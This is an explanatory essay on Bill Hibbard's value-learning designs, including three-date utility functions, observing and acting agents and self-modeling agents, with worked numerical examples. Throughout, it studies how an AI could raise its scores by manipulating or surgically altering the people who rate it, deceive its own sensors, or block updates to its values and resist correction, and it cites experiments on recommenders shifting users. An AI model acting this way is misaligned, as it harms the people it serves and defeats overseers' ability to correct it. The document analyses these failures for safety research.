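# Learning human values from evaluations over time: tracking the designers' intent without manipulating the evaluators

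## An agent that learns what people value

Value learning is the part of AI safety research concerned with how a machine could use evidence about people to learn what they want, instead of pursuing a goal that its programmers wrote in advance. The evidence often consists of people's evaluations of outcomes, and the machine works towards outcomes it expects them to judge well. But people's judgements change over the years, and the machine's own actions can be one of the causes. A designer therefore has to decide whose judgements the machine should follow, and from what point in time.

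In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard described this choice as a dilemma. If each action is judged by people as they were just before the machine took it, the standard changes with them, as the designers intended, but the machine may gain over time by making people easier to please. If every action is judged by people as they were on a single date, the machine gains nothing by changing anyone. But its designers still want to update its values occasionally, and the machine now has a reason to resist.

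Hibbard imagines a future in which everyone owns an electronic companion, perhaps in a phone or a piece of jewellery, that orders food, places calls, picks out the news, plays chess and makes conversation. Suppose a woman gets hers at twenty-five, when she likes late nights and restaurant food. By thirty-five she likes neither, and a companion that still served her old tastes would serve her badly. But over those ten years the companion has also chosen much of what she read, reminded her to call some friends and not others, and suggested most of her dinners. It has caused some of the changes in her tastes, and she might have trouble saying which. If success means her approval at thirty-five, the companion can succeed either by serving her well or by having turned her into someone who approves easily.

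In Hibbard's own, darker version of the story, one corporation runs all the companions from a central server, and its chief executive tells the server to maximise profits. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, he warned that people will want close, personal relationships with such systems, and that this closeness makes manipulation possible.

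### Histories, utilities and a learned model

Time runs in discrete steps. At step *t*, the agent, a machine that acts on the world, takes an action *a*ₜ and receives an observation *o*ₜ. The interaction history *h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) is the record so far. The agent has no other information, so it must infer anything about a person's health or mood from this history.

A utility function *u* assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent acts to make these numbers high. Utility need not mean pleasure or money. It can represent any preferences that are complete (of any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A). Hibbard argues that an agent whose preferences lack either property may be unable to choose.

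Since the agent can't be sure what an action will lead to, it weighs outcomes by their probabilities. In one of Hibbard's examples, a robot police officer sees a gunman aiming at a victim. The gunman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard gives each outcome a value, from 0 if both die to 1 if nobody is shot. For each action, he multiplies these values by made-up probabilities and adds the results. Shooting at the gunman scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the robot shoots.

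Most actions have consequences over many steps, and here discounting comes in. A discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks utility the further off it lies; with γ = 0.9, utility two steps ahead counts for 0.81 of its face value. The agent's planning then takes the form of two equations applied in turn:

*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · max over actions *a* of *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = sum over observations *o* of ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*)

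The worth of a history is its utility now plus the discounted worth of the best next action. The worth of an action is the average worth of the histories it might produce, weighted by their probabilities ρ. Hibbard compares this to a chess game in which the agent and the world take turns. He suggests setting the discount factor γ close to 1, so that long-term consequences count heavily. This matters for the woman with the companion, because altering someone's tastes takes effort now and brings the agent utility later, so an agent that looks far ahead has more reason to do it.

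The probabilities ρ come from the environment model, the agent's learned account of how the world responds to actions. Hibbard's rule for learning one is to consider programs that could have generated the observations in the history, and to pick the program *q* with the highest score

*P*(*h* | *q*) × 2⁻ⁿ

where *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* produces the observations in *h*, given the actions, and *n* is the length of *q* in bits. The first factor rewards fit and the second rewards shortness. Hibbard restricts the search to programs with a fixed limit on memory, which may make random choices.

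His small example has a history of three steps with the observations 1, 0, 1. One candidate program ignores the agent's actions and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives the history probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program outputs the fixed list "1, 0, 1" and gives the history probability 1, but it has to contain the list, and every extra bit of length halves the score. If the second program is three bits longer, it scores 0.125 against 0.128, so the random program scores slightly higher. On long histories the fixed-list program scores far lower, because its list keeps growing while the random program stays the same size.

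Hibbard also works through a program with a hidden internal state that responds to the agent's actions. It fits the same history better, giving it probability 0.224, but a single extra bit of length would halve that to 0.112, and the shorter program would be preferred. Three observations are too few to justify believing in a hidden state, but a long history can be enough. People's values are a hidden state of this sort, because the agent never observes them directly and they respond to what it does. Since people are part of the environment, an agent with a good enough model of its environment will be able to predict how its actions would change their judgements, whether or not anyone wanted it to learn that.

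### Why the values must be learned, and then relearned

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the standard reason for doubting that anyone can write human values down, which would be simpler than having a machine learn them. A very capable machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient could still steal resources or kidnap test subjects without violating the instruction. Intelligence doesn't prevent this, because a machine may work out what its makers meant and have no motive to act on it, much as people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

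Hibbard argues that an agent should learn human values from data, largely because people are poor at explaining their own values. He cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. He also points to machine translation, where statistical learning from large samples of actual language use did better than rules written by expert linguists. He thinks statistical learning will also work better for values. Soares makes a similar comparison with vision, where nobody can write a formal definition of a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to recognise one.

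Learning brings its own inaccuracy. An agent has no direct access to the world, so its designers have to define utility over the agent's model of the world. If they want John Smith to be healthy, the agent must find what corresponds to "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model. The agent builds that model from a limited history and with limited computing power (the search for the best program takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the history, so any real system will use shortcuts), so the resulting utility function can only approximate what the designers had in mind. Good data doesn't remove the problem. Soares describes a training set of happy people, rated high, and suffering people, rated low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and robots that imitate happiness would satisfy it. The training set doesn't include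 such robots with a low rating because their low value seemed too obvious to specify.

So the agent should recompute its utility function as its history and computing power grow. Even with unlimited data, it should still do this because people change. Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that an agent serving an evolving humanity must periodically redefine its utility function.

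He uses the term *design intention* for what the designers mean the agent to do, as opposed to what its present utility function rewards. For the agent he proposes, the design intention includes a utility function that gets more accurate as the agent's model improves, evolves as humanity evolves, and gives the agent no way to raise its score by modifying human values. The last two requirements are in tension, because the agent should follow changes in people's values but not gain from causing them, and the two are hard to separate in the case of the woman and her companion.

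### Three failures that are easy to confuse

An agent can deceive its own sensors instead of doing what its designers intended. The classic example is a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner wired electrodes into the reward centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever to switch on the current. In later experiments, rats preferred the current to food, to the point of starvation. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the same problem in 2011 with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal will use the box because the reward is always at its maximum inside it.

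Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the state of the world rather than from raw observations. In his toy example, the agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable that it has to infer from its readings. It can match the variable about 99 per cent of the time by observing the world, but only 50 per cent of the time by guessing if it fakes its readings, so it chooses not to fake them. An agent that could foresee everything would no longer need to observe the world, so the result depends on the world staying somewhat unpredictable, which seems a safe assumption about ours.

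The remedy for self-deception does not stop an agent from altering its evaluators. Hibbard illustrates this with an agent that performs brain surgery on a man so that he will approve of it whether or not it helps him. The agent's sensors work, its model is accurate, and the man really does approve, but his approval no longer depends on whether the agent helps him. Hibbard credits Marcus Hutter, who in 2005 discussed the possibility that an AI rewarded by humans would manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. Soares points out that a flat ban on influencing people would not work, because even asking the operator a question to clear up an ambiguity affects the operator in some way.

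The remaining failure is that an agent may block updates to its own values. Soares imagines a system that currently gives high ratings to a world full of happy-looking robots. It correctly predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and that it would then build fewer robots. If it can remove the part of itself that learns from the data, doing so is its best action by its current ratings. Hibbard describes the problem as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition: the definition calls for updates, but the agent chooses actions by its current utility function, and updates score badly by that function. Stuart Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. Programmers could try to protect the relevant code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust such protection once a system can model and modify itself, and he knew of no complete solution in 2015.

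### Hibbard's proposal of 2001

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in a computer graphics newsletter, proposed an earlier scheme that could lead to the second kind of trouble, the altering of evaluators. Machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. What they learned would then be used to reinforce an AI's behaviour, so that it did more of whatever made people happy.

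Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, cited the column as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) replied that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network. That may be fair, but a better learning algorithm only gives a better recogniser of happiness, and the difficulty is what a powerful agent does to make the recogniser respond.

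Soares argues that an agent that maximises recognised signs of happiness would mostly produce huge numbers of cheap robots that mimic them. If the designers insist on real human beings, the agent can drug people. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each patch blocks one method, and the agent searches for another. The patches also lead the agent to change the people the recogniser was supposed to read, instead of fooling it with fakes, and the recogniser may then be making no error.

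In 2008 Hibbard restated the idea in terms of "long-term life satisfaction", which an AI would learn to recognise in humans. This rules out some crude tricks, such as drugging people to make them smile, because the effect may not last, but the AI could still make people permanently easy to satisfy. He published a retraction in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), and in the 2015 book he says that the original proposal might cause an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. His solution was to stop using evaluations by people whom the agent's actions will have shaped. He instead proposed what he calls a three-argument utility function, which lets people at one time evaluate outcomes at another.

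## Three dates in one evaluation

Hibbard writes the three-argument utility function as

*u*(*h*ₗ, *h*ₖ, *h*ⱼ)

where each argument is an interaction history that ends on its own date. From the history up to time *l*, the agent learns its environment model. With that model it simulates people as they are at time *k*. These simulated people look at the world as it is at time *j* and rate it, and the agent combines their ratings into a single number between 0 and 1.

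Suppose the woman's electronic companion learned its model of her from data up to her twenty-fifth birthday. It can simulate her at twenty-five and let her judge the life she will have at thirty-five, and she may be dismayed to find herself in bed by ten. It can also simulate her at thirty-five and let her judge the same evenings, which now suit her. Only the date of the judge differs between the two cases. The judge can also be later than the outcome, as when the woman at thirty-five looks back on her life at thirty.

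If people rate the life they are living, *k* equals *j*, and an agent that changes a person also changes the rating. Hibbard separated the two dates to break this link. If *k* lies in the future, the model has to predict what the person will be like, whereas for a past *k* the agent also has its records of that person. The program that simulates the person still comes from data up to *l*, but the agent runs it on the history up to *k*, so the simulated person has lived through everything the agent had observed by *k*.

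### One agent learns and another acts

All this requires a very good model of people. Hibbard argues that only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI is not safe until it knows them. To solve this problem, his 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* divides the work between two agents. The first observes and learns a model but never acts. When the model is good enough, at a time step he calls *m*, the second agent starts to act in the world and uses the model to work out what people value.

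To learn how the world responds to actions, the observing agent needs a history that includes actions, but it is not allowed to take any. So a large number of simpler AI systems, which Hibbard calls surrogates, act in its place. Each surrogate talks with one person and never with the other surrogates, so none can build a model of society as a whole. The observing agent watches these conversations, and people's interactions with each other and with physical objects, for as long as its designers decide, and then reports its model.

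Hibbard proves that the observing agent will report the model accurately and do nothing else. The agent's only task is to find the program with the best score for fit and shortness, and that score depends only on the history and the program. The history is complete before the search begins, so nothing in the report can improve the score. The agent also makes no predictions, so it never works out what people will do with its report. The proof does not cover the surrogates, which talk with people throughout the period and might well change them. Hibbard assumes that the surrogates are safe.

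The two stages also give the designers some control over the quality of the acting agent's initial values. They can prolong the observation, or give the observing agent more computing power, before anything acts on the result.

### How a simulated person rates a world

Since the surrogates talked with people, the model includes how people talk, and the acting agent can question a simulated person in ordinary language and read the reply. In the simple case where *k* equals *j*, it asks the person to rate their recent experience between 0 and 1. Designers don't have to understand how the model works inside, which Hibbard thinks nobody knows how to do. The agent can repeat the question for an enormous number of possible lives, most of which the real person would never think of if asked to write down their values. For small children and others who can't judge, it questions their simulated parents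 or guardians.

When *k* and *j* differ, the agent runs two copies of the model and connects them:

1. It runs one copy to a possible state of the world at time *j*, and the other to a possible state of the person at time *k*.
2. It asks the person at *k* to rate the world at *j*.
3. It turns what it can observe of the world at *j* into pictures and sound, and passes them to the person at *k*.
4. It treats her reactions as controls, so that she can move about in that world and look more closely at whatever interests her.
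5. When she gives a number, it records the number and stops. There is a time limit.

The model is probabilistic, so the same person may give different numbers on different runs. The agent averages them, weighted by their probabilities. It also averages over the states the person might be in at *k* and the states the world might be in at *j*, because the history never fully determines either.

The person sees and hears the world she rates but does not live in it. Hibbard accepts that this is less accurate than experience, but he thinks an exploratory tour can reveal much about someone's health, freedom and happiness, and that people on the whole will give catastrophes low ratings. In the 2012 paper he argued that every sane person rates human extinction near the bottom of the scale, so the agent will avoid it. This argument is reasonable for extinction but less reassuring about the quiet evenings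 of a woman of thirty-five, which her younger self might misjudge after a short visit.

### Combining the ratings, and deciding whose count

In the simplest version, the agent averages everyone's ratings. Hibbard admits that adding up different people's numbers has no rigorous basis, since one person's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's. But an agent that couldn't combine people's values would have to serve one person, and if the agent were powerful, that person would become a dictator. The fixed scale works like one person, one vote, because nobody can contribute more than 1 or less than 0. Somebody who gives every world the same rating has no effect on the agent's choices. Averaging over many people also reduces some of the effect of inconsistencies in each person's judgements.

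However, some people can be miserable even when the average rating is high. The philosopher John Rawls held that economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Under the corresponding rule, the agent would maximise the lowest rating that anyone gives. Hibbard thinks this goes too far, because the agent would help only the least contented person and could achieve nothing if that person were inconsolable. He settles on a compromise in which the agent applies a function *f* to each rating before averaging. The function always rises, but less and less steeply, so raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one.

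Hibbard leaves the choice of *f* open. One function that meets his conditions is *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2. With this function, lifting someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to that person's contribution, while lifting them from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. He compares the effect to progressive taxation. The curve determines how far the agent favours the badly off, so the designers make a political decision when they choose it.

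The agent could also raise the average by changing whose ratings go into it, for example by creating people who are easy to please. To prevent this, the designers list the people alive when the acting agent starts, and only their ratings count. A fixed list would go out of date as children are born, so Hibbard suggests that the people on the list at each time step decide by consensus who belongs on it at the next. They could also admit beings created by new means who deserve to have their values represented. But this relies on the judgement of people whom the agent may already have influenced.

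People who are dead at the evaluation date *k* stay on the list with a rating of 0. Suppose three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the agent removed dead people from the list, the death of the person who gave 0.1 would raise the average to 0.85, and the agent would have an incentive to kill. With a rating of 0 for that person, the average falls to about 0.57. Someone who is alive at *k* and sees a world in which she has died by *j* rates that world herself.

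Hibbard also considered removing people from the list only after they had died, just before the agent computes its next action. He thought this would give the agent no motive to cause deaths, but it would change the agent's values in a way that conflicts with the values it is currently maximising. He preferred to avoid this inconsistency, which is the cause of an agent's resistance to updates. Deaths gave him a further reason to reject the rule that maximises the lowest rating. Under that rule, a single dead person's 0 would remain the minimum for ever, whatever the agent did.

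### Do simulated people answer as real ones would?

Hibbard likens the arrangement to a democracy, except that the agent predicts the outcomes, which voters normally do themselves, and the voters are simulated, because there are too many possible futures for real people to judge. The method depends on the simulated people giving the same ratings that the real ones would. He points out that long-married couples can finish each other's sentences, and expects a superhuman AI that has observed people for long enough to do at least as well. To approximate his equations, a real system would have to sample possible futures and break its model into parts, such as a separate part for conversation with each person.

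Nobody has built such a model. The nearest evidence comes from language models used to imitate survey respondents. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) a participant's interview and some of the survey answers, and had it predict the rest. It matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers to a long-running survey of social attitudes. Given only age, gender and similar facts, it matched 60.4 per cent, roughly the same as always guessing the most common answer.

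The simulations should be judged against how consistently people repeat their own answers. When Park and colleagues asked the participants the same questions two weeks later, 79.5 per cent of the answers were the same. By that standard, the simulations come quite close. However, they predicted choices in the economic games no better than simulations built from demographic facts alone, and simulated players still behaved more rationally than real ones. The rich material removed only about half of most other distortions, such as biased averages and too little variety among people. This matters for Hibbard's average, which evens out random errors but keeps any error that all the simulated people share.

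Predicting someone's answers at a later date appears to be harder. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. They built simulated respondents from answers given before 2023 and compared the simulated answers with those people's later ones. On the panel's regular questions, about subjects such as health, family, politics and values, the best versions matched 53 to 54 per cent of answers exactly. A language model given no information about the individual matched 48 per cent. The simulations did worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual patterns of answers. A value-learning agent would constantly ask subjective questions, and a concave *f* protects people with low ratings only if the agent predicts those ratings correctly.

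Errors can also look like changes of mind. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated people with real ones who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Real people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 per cent of cases. With one of the language models tested, existing methods produced such switches in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases, and the paper's proposed method reduced this to 7.4 per cent. An agent that compares a person's values at two dates would need similar reliability, or it would find shifts that never happened. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulating people over time as an unsolved task for language models.

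The results don't refute Hibbard's assumption, because they come from testing today's language models on questionnaires, and he had in mind a much more capable system that had watched people for years. But the assumption would be difficult to confirm even for a better system. A researcher can check a simulated answer by asking the real person, but the companion needs the twenty-five-year-old woman's opinion of a life ten years later, when she can no longer answer as her younger self. The design also needs intimate records of everybody. Hibbard calls it very intrusive, and suggests that people might consent to the modelling in exchange for having their values count.

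### An agent that scores its past actions

So far the acting agent plans by looking ahead, and more computing power would let it do this more accurately. But such an agent can't properly work out what an upgrade is worth, because it would have to use its current computing power to calculate what it would do with more.

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, his first 2014 paper on the subject, Hibbard proposed that the agent instead learn from its record how well its actions turn out. He calls this a self-modeling agent. In his chess example, a programmer can measure how a program's rating rises with the depth of its search, and so predict how strong an improved version will be before building it. Benja Fallenstein, a colleague at MIRI, similarly explained that if your average score has gone up every time you upgraded your hardware, a model much too small to simulate the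 world can still predict that another upgrade will help.

The agent needs a score for each past action. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, defines the past value of the action at step *i*, computed at the present step *t*, as

*pv*ₜ(*i*, *l*, *k*) = [sum over *j* from *i* to *t* of γʲ⁻ⁱ · *u*(*h*ₗ, *h*ₖ, *h*ⱼ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

rounded to one of a finite set of numbers. The sum runs over every outcome since the action, discounted by γ, and the three-argument utility function supplies the ratings. For a given score *l* and *k* stay fixed while *j* moves, so the same people, simulated by the same model, judge the whole series of outcomes.

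Suppose γ is 0.9, the action took place at step 8, and it is now step 10. If people rate the three outcomes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 0.5 + 0.54 + 0.648 = 1.688. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives a past value of about 6.2. An action whose outcomes all got the top rating of 1 would score 10, however long ago it happened. The division makes old and new actions comparable by scaling each sum up to what it would be if the outcomes continued forever, in effect treating the outcomes so far as typical of those to come. A recent action whose harm takes time to appear will therefore look better than it should until then.

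The agent then makes a new history in which each past action is followed by its score. It looks for the program that best explains this history, using the same rule as for its environment model. That program predicts scores from actions, and the agent takes the available action with the highest expected score.

The agent looks only one action ahead. Long-term consequences still affect its choices, because the scores it learned from reflect what followed earlier actions. If the companion once reminded the woman to call a friend and she valued the friendship for years, that reminder has a high score, and the companion can learn to give similar reminders without simulating the next ten years of her life. Hibbard compares the agent to DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games from their scores. He adds that the agent would learn faster if the history also included its observations,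 just as the Atari program would have struggled without seeing the screen.

In an email, Hibbard (2015) described what the agent learns as a function from its history and a proposed action to a value. He stressed that this function can cover every part of the agent's definition, including how its environment model and utility function change over time. An agent that has learned how its values are updated can treat further updates as a normal part of its future. This is the design's main attraction for value learning, and it depends on past scores having followed the earlier updates.

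An agent that learns from the past knows nothing about kinds of action it has never taken. Hibbard therefore adds a training period in which the designers force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on the agent, so that it can learn their effects before it is free to choose. They also sometimes make it act at random. The agent can itself choose to act at random, in case a more powerful agent learns to predict it, as in the game where one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they don't. The agent learns a score for the decision to choose at random, whichever action comes up.

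### Two dates left to choose

The formula for past values fixes *j*, which runs over all the outcomes since the action. The date of the model, *l*, can be any step from *m*, when the acting agent starts, up to the step before the action. The date of the evaluators, *k*, can be any step from *l* up to the present.

In the 2014 version, Hibbard noticed that the definition could become circular, because the scores depend on the utility function, the utility function depends on the model, and the agent learns the model from a history that contains the scores. Taking the model from before the action breaks the circle. But many earlier steps would work, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose judgement should count.

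If *l* and *k* are both the step just before each action, the agent learns to follow people's values as they change, but it can raise its scores by changing those values itself. If *l* stays at *m* and people at one date *k* judge all the actions, the agent gains nothing by changing anyone, but it has a reason to stop its designers from moving that date forward as humanity changes.

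## Judging each action by the people of its time

If *l* and *k* are both *i* − 1, the evaluation date moves with each action, and people score the action as they were just before it. Suppose the companion booked a table for the woman when she was twenty-five. The agent simulates her at that age, using the model it had then, and has her rate everything that has followed the booking so far. When the companion orders her groceries ten years later, her thirty-five-year-old self does the rating.

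Each action is judged by people as they were when it was taken, even if its outcomes come later. Suppose the companion helps her buy a flat above a bar when she is twenty-five. By thirty-five the noise keeps her awake, but her younger self, who wanted to live there, still scores the purchase. Her older self judges only what the companion does next, such as finding her a quieter street.

### Learning how values change

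Hibbard argues that an agent with these dates learns the design intention. The scores in its record come from a long series of judges with different tastes. In the companion's record, late restaurant bookings score well for some years, then less well, then badly. A program that contained only the woman's tastes at twenty-five, or only her present tastes, would get some of these scores wrong. To explain the whole record, a program needs some account of how the scoring changes. The agent therefore learns the procedure that keeps revising its values, whereas a snapshot would give it only the latest result.

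This is how Hibbard hopes to avoid an agent that blocks its own updates. Since the agent's predictions already account for the updates, no part of its definition has to overrule its choices, and he sees less reason for it to rewrite the definition. But the record has to show the change clearly. If the woman's tastes changed only last month, the agent's preference for short programs may lead it to choose one that misses the change, in which case the companion will keep booking late tables for a while.

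Hibbard accepts that letting a powerful agent's utility function evolve may be risky. He thinks the bigger risk is a function that differs greatly from people's current values, because people would regard a world run to serve their old values as a catastrophe. He expects values to change a lot, because people want to be richer, more intelligent and better educated, and because education and relief from poverty have changed values before. An AI that served people well would probably speed this up, and he hopes the result would be more agreement about the common good. So he isn't asking for an agent that leaves people's values unchanged, since he expects even a well-behaved one to change them considerably.

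An agent that follows people's values will keep following them when those values get worse. Hibbard admits that trusting people's collective judgement has risks, and mentions that the Nazis came to power in a democracy. Judging each action by the people of its time doesn't protect against this, even if the agent did nothing to cause the change in values.

### Why altering people might pay

According to Hibbard, the moving date also gives the agent an incentive to modify people so that its actions get high scores. His book supports this by referring back to its argument about an agent that plans ahead, which has roughly these premises:

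1. The agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to high utility.
2. Its utility comes from people's ratings.
3. People are part of the environment, so the agent's actions can change them, and a good model predicts how.
4. After a change, the changed people supply the ratings.
5. Some changed people would give higher ratings than they gave before.

It follows that the agent can gain by changing people. The fifth premise is an assumption about human beings, but a modest one.

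In the original argument, people rate the world they live in, so altered people rate even the step on which the agent altered them. With a moving date, the people who rate that step are still unaltered, and they may hate what the agent does. If so, the agent gets a low rating for that step and has to make up for it later.

A small example with invented numbers shows when this is worthwhile. There is no discounting. Unaltered people rate a step 0.6 if the agent helps them, and 0.3 if it is altering people or has already done so. Altered people rate every step 0.9, whatever the agent does. The agent can help throughout, or alter people on the first step. Over three steps, the totals depend on who does the rating:

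| Who rates each step | Help throughout | Alter first |
|---|---|---|
| People just after the step | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7 |
| People just before the step | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1 |
| People before the first step | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 |

If the people just before each step judge it, altering people scores 2.1 over three steps and helping them scores 1.8. The two plans tie at 1.2 over two steps, and each further step adds 0.3 to the advantage of altering. Delaying the alteration reduces the gain, so an agent that helps on the first of three steps and alters people on the second gets 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.8, the same as helping throughout.

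The unaltered people can't do much about this by objecting more strongly, because the fixed rating scale limits how much weight their objection to being changed can carry. If they gave the altering step a 0, the lowest possible rating, the plans would tie over three steps, and altering would win over four steps.

Only steep discounting removes the gain. Over an endless future with γ = 0.9, helping is worth 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and altering is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 8.4. With these ratings, altering is worth more whenever γ is above 0.5, and Hibbard wants γ close to 1.

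*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would want more once he believed them. The first exposure scores −100 points by Bob's original standards, and each later one scores 100 by his new standards. Leaving him alone scores 10 a step. If the system adds up points by Bob's standards at each moment, which the paper calls real-time reward, influencing him totals 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but 100 over three steps, compared with 30.

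Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a known action permanently switches one to the other. If the best long-run average is higher after the switch than without it, then every best plan over a long enough horizon causes the switch. A one-off loss doesn't change this, because its share of the average shrinks towards zero. The help-or-alter example meets the condition, since 0.9 is more than 0.6.

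An agent that maximises the sum will act on the incentive to alter people, whether or not the sum means anything. It may mean little, because a 0.9 from an altered person and a 0.3 from an unaltered one are arguably not amounts of the same thing. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves. This doubt is a good reason not to take 2.1 as proof that altering people is better for them.

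### The self-modeling agent does not add the scores this way

The totals of 2.1 and 1.8 use a separate judge for each step, whereas a past value uses one judge to rate every outcome since the action. Hibbard's formula would divide by zero without discounting, so this example uses γ = 0.9. A steady rating of 0.6 then gives a past value of 6, and 0.3 gives 3, however many steps have passed.

The people just before the altering action judge it, and they are still unaltered. They rate that step and all the later ones 0.3, so the altering action has a past value of 3. A helpful action followed by more help has a past value of 6. Once people are altered, whatever the agent does next scores 9, but those high scores count only toward the later actions.

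The self-modeling agent looks only one action ahead, so it compares 3 with 6 and helps, as long as its predictions are accurate and people are still unaltered. A longer future doesn't change this, because the same judges would rate the extra steps 0.3 in one case and 0.6 in the other.

So the incentive does not follow from the policy Hibbard defines for the self-modeling agent. The argument also needs the agent to count the scores of its later actions when it decides whether to alter people, which a planning agent does but this one does not.

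The same book contains an agent for which the argument does hold. Hibbard writes a utility function for an agent that plans ahead, to study whether the design intention would survive self-modification. In this function, people at time *t* − 1 rate the history up to time *t*. He attaches a condition meant to prevent the agent from altering people. Without that condition, the agent adds 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 and prefers to alter them. He notes that this function is similar but not identical to the scores of the self-modeling agent. In the help-or-alter example, the difference reverses the choice.

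An agent that looks only one action ahead can still take into account that action's later effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that maximises only its immediate reward. It chooses clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned. An agent can therefore change people for the worse without planning ahead. Hibbard's agent has some protection against this, because its score for each action includes the damage that action causes later.

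However, this protection takes time to work. Suppose the companion shows the woman a sensational article. She rates the first outcome 0.8, but she would rate everything afterwards 0.3 by the standards she had before reading it. With γ = 0.9, the article's past value is 8 after one step, compared with 6 for ordinary help. It falls to about 5.6 after two steps and 4.8 after three. If a step lasts a minute and the damage takes years to appear, articles like this will look better than ordinary help for years.

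### How the incentive could return

The self-modeling agent's restraint depends on accurate predictions, and some approximations to Hibbard's equations would wrongly assign high scores to actions that alter the evaluators.

Suppose the altering action is a kind of flattery that the woman dislikes at first but soon comes to depend on. During training, the companion happens to flatter her three times in a row. The first time scores 3, because her earlier self judges it, and the next two score 9 each. A simple program that predicts one average score per action would predict 7 for flattery, against 6 for the help the companion gave before. A more complicated program could track whether the flattery has already changed her, and would correctly predict a low score for flattering someone it hasn't yet affected. But that program takes more bits to write, and a permanent change leaves only one low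 score in her record, followed by a high score each time the companion flatters her again.

Some experiments have produced this kind of mistake in a much simpler agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous choices. Cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward on the next step by a full point. An agent set to maximise only its present reward should therefore never cooperate, except when it explores at random. But agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

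The agents couldn't see their previous choice, and they usually repeated it. Most of their experience of cooperating therefore came just after they had cooperated, when the reward was higher, so cooperation looked better than it was. The five runs show that an agent set to ignore the future may not do so, though so few runs of a toy game are weak evidence about a companion. Hibbard's agent is better placed to avoid this mistake because its history contains its past actions, so it can in principle distinguish flattering someone for the first time from doing so for the third.

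The incentive could also return through the way people select agents. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner aimed only at its present reward, but large groups often learned to cooperate. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection produced a recommender that predicted clicks better and changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, and selection increased that effect.

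A company that tested many versions of the companion might do something similar. After three steps, a version that alters people has scored 3, 9 and 9, an average of 7, while a version that always helps averages 6. If the company keeps the versions with the highest averages, it will favour companions that alter people, even if none of them ever chose an action for that purpose. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that a learner would not benefit from its own earlier actions. This greatly reduced the problem in their simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

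Engineers might also bring the incentive back while trying to make the agent efficient. Hibbard suggests that methods like those behind DeepMind's Atari program could supply the approximations he needs. That program valued each move by the points that followed, including points from later moves. If engineers used people's current ratings as the points, the agent would add 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Hibbard also proposes giving the search for a self-model some ready-made parts of the forward-planning equations, which wouldn't count towards a program's length. A program that adds up later scores would then count as shorter, so the search would be more likely to select it, although the program would still have to fit the recorded past values.

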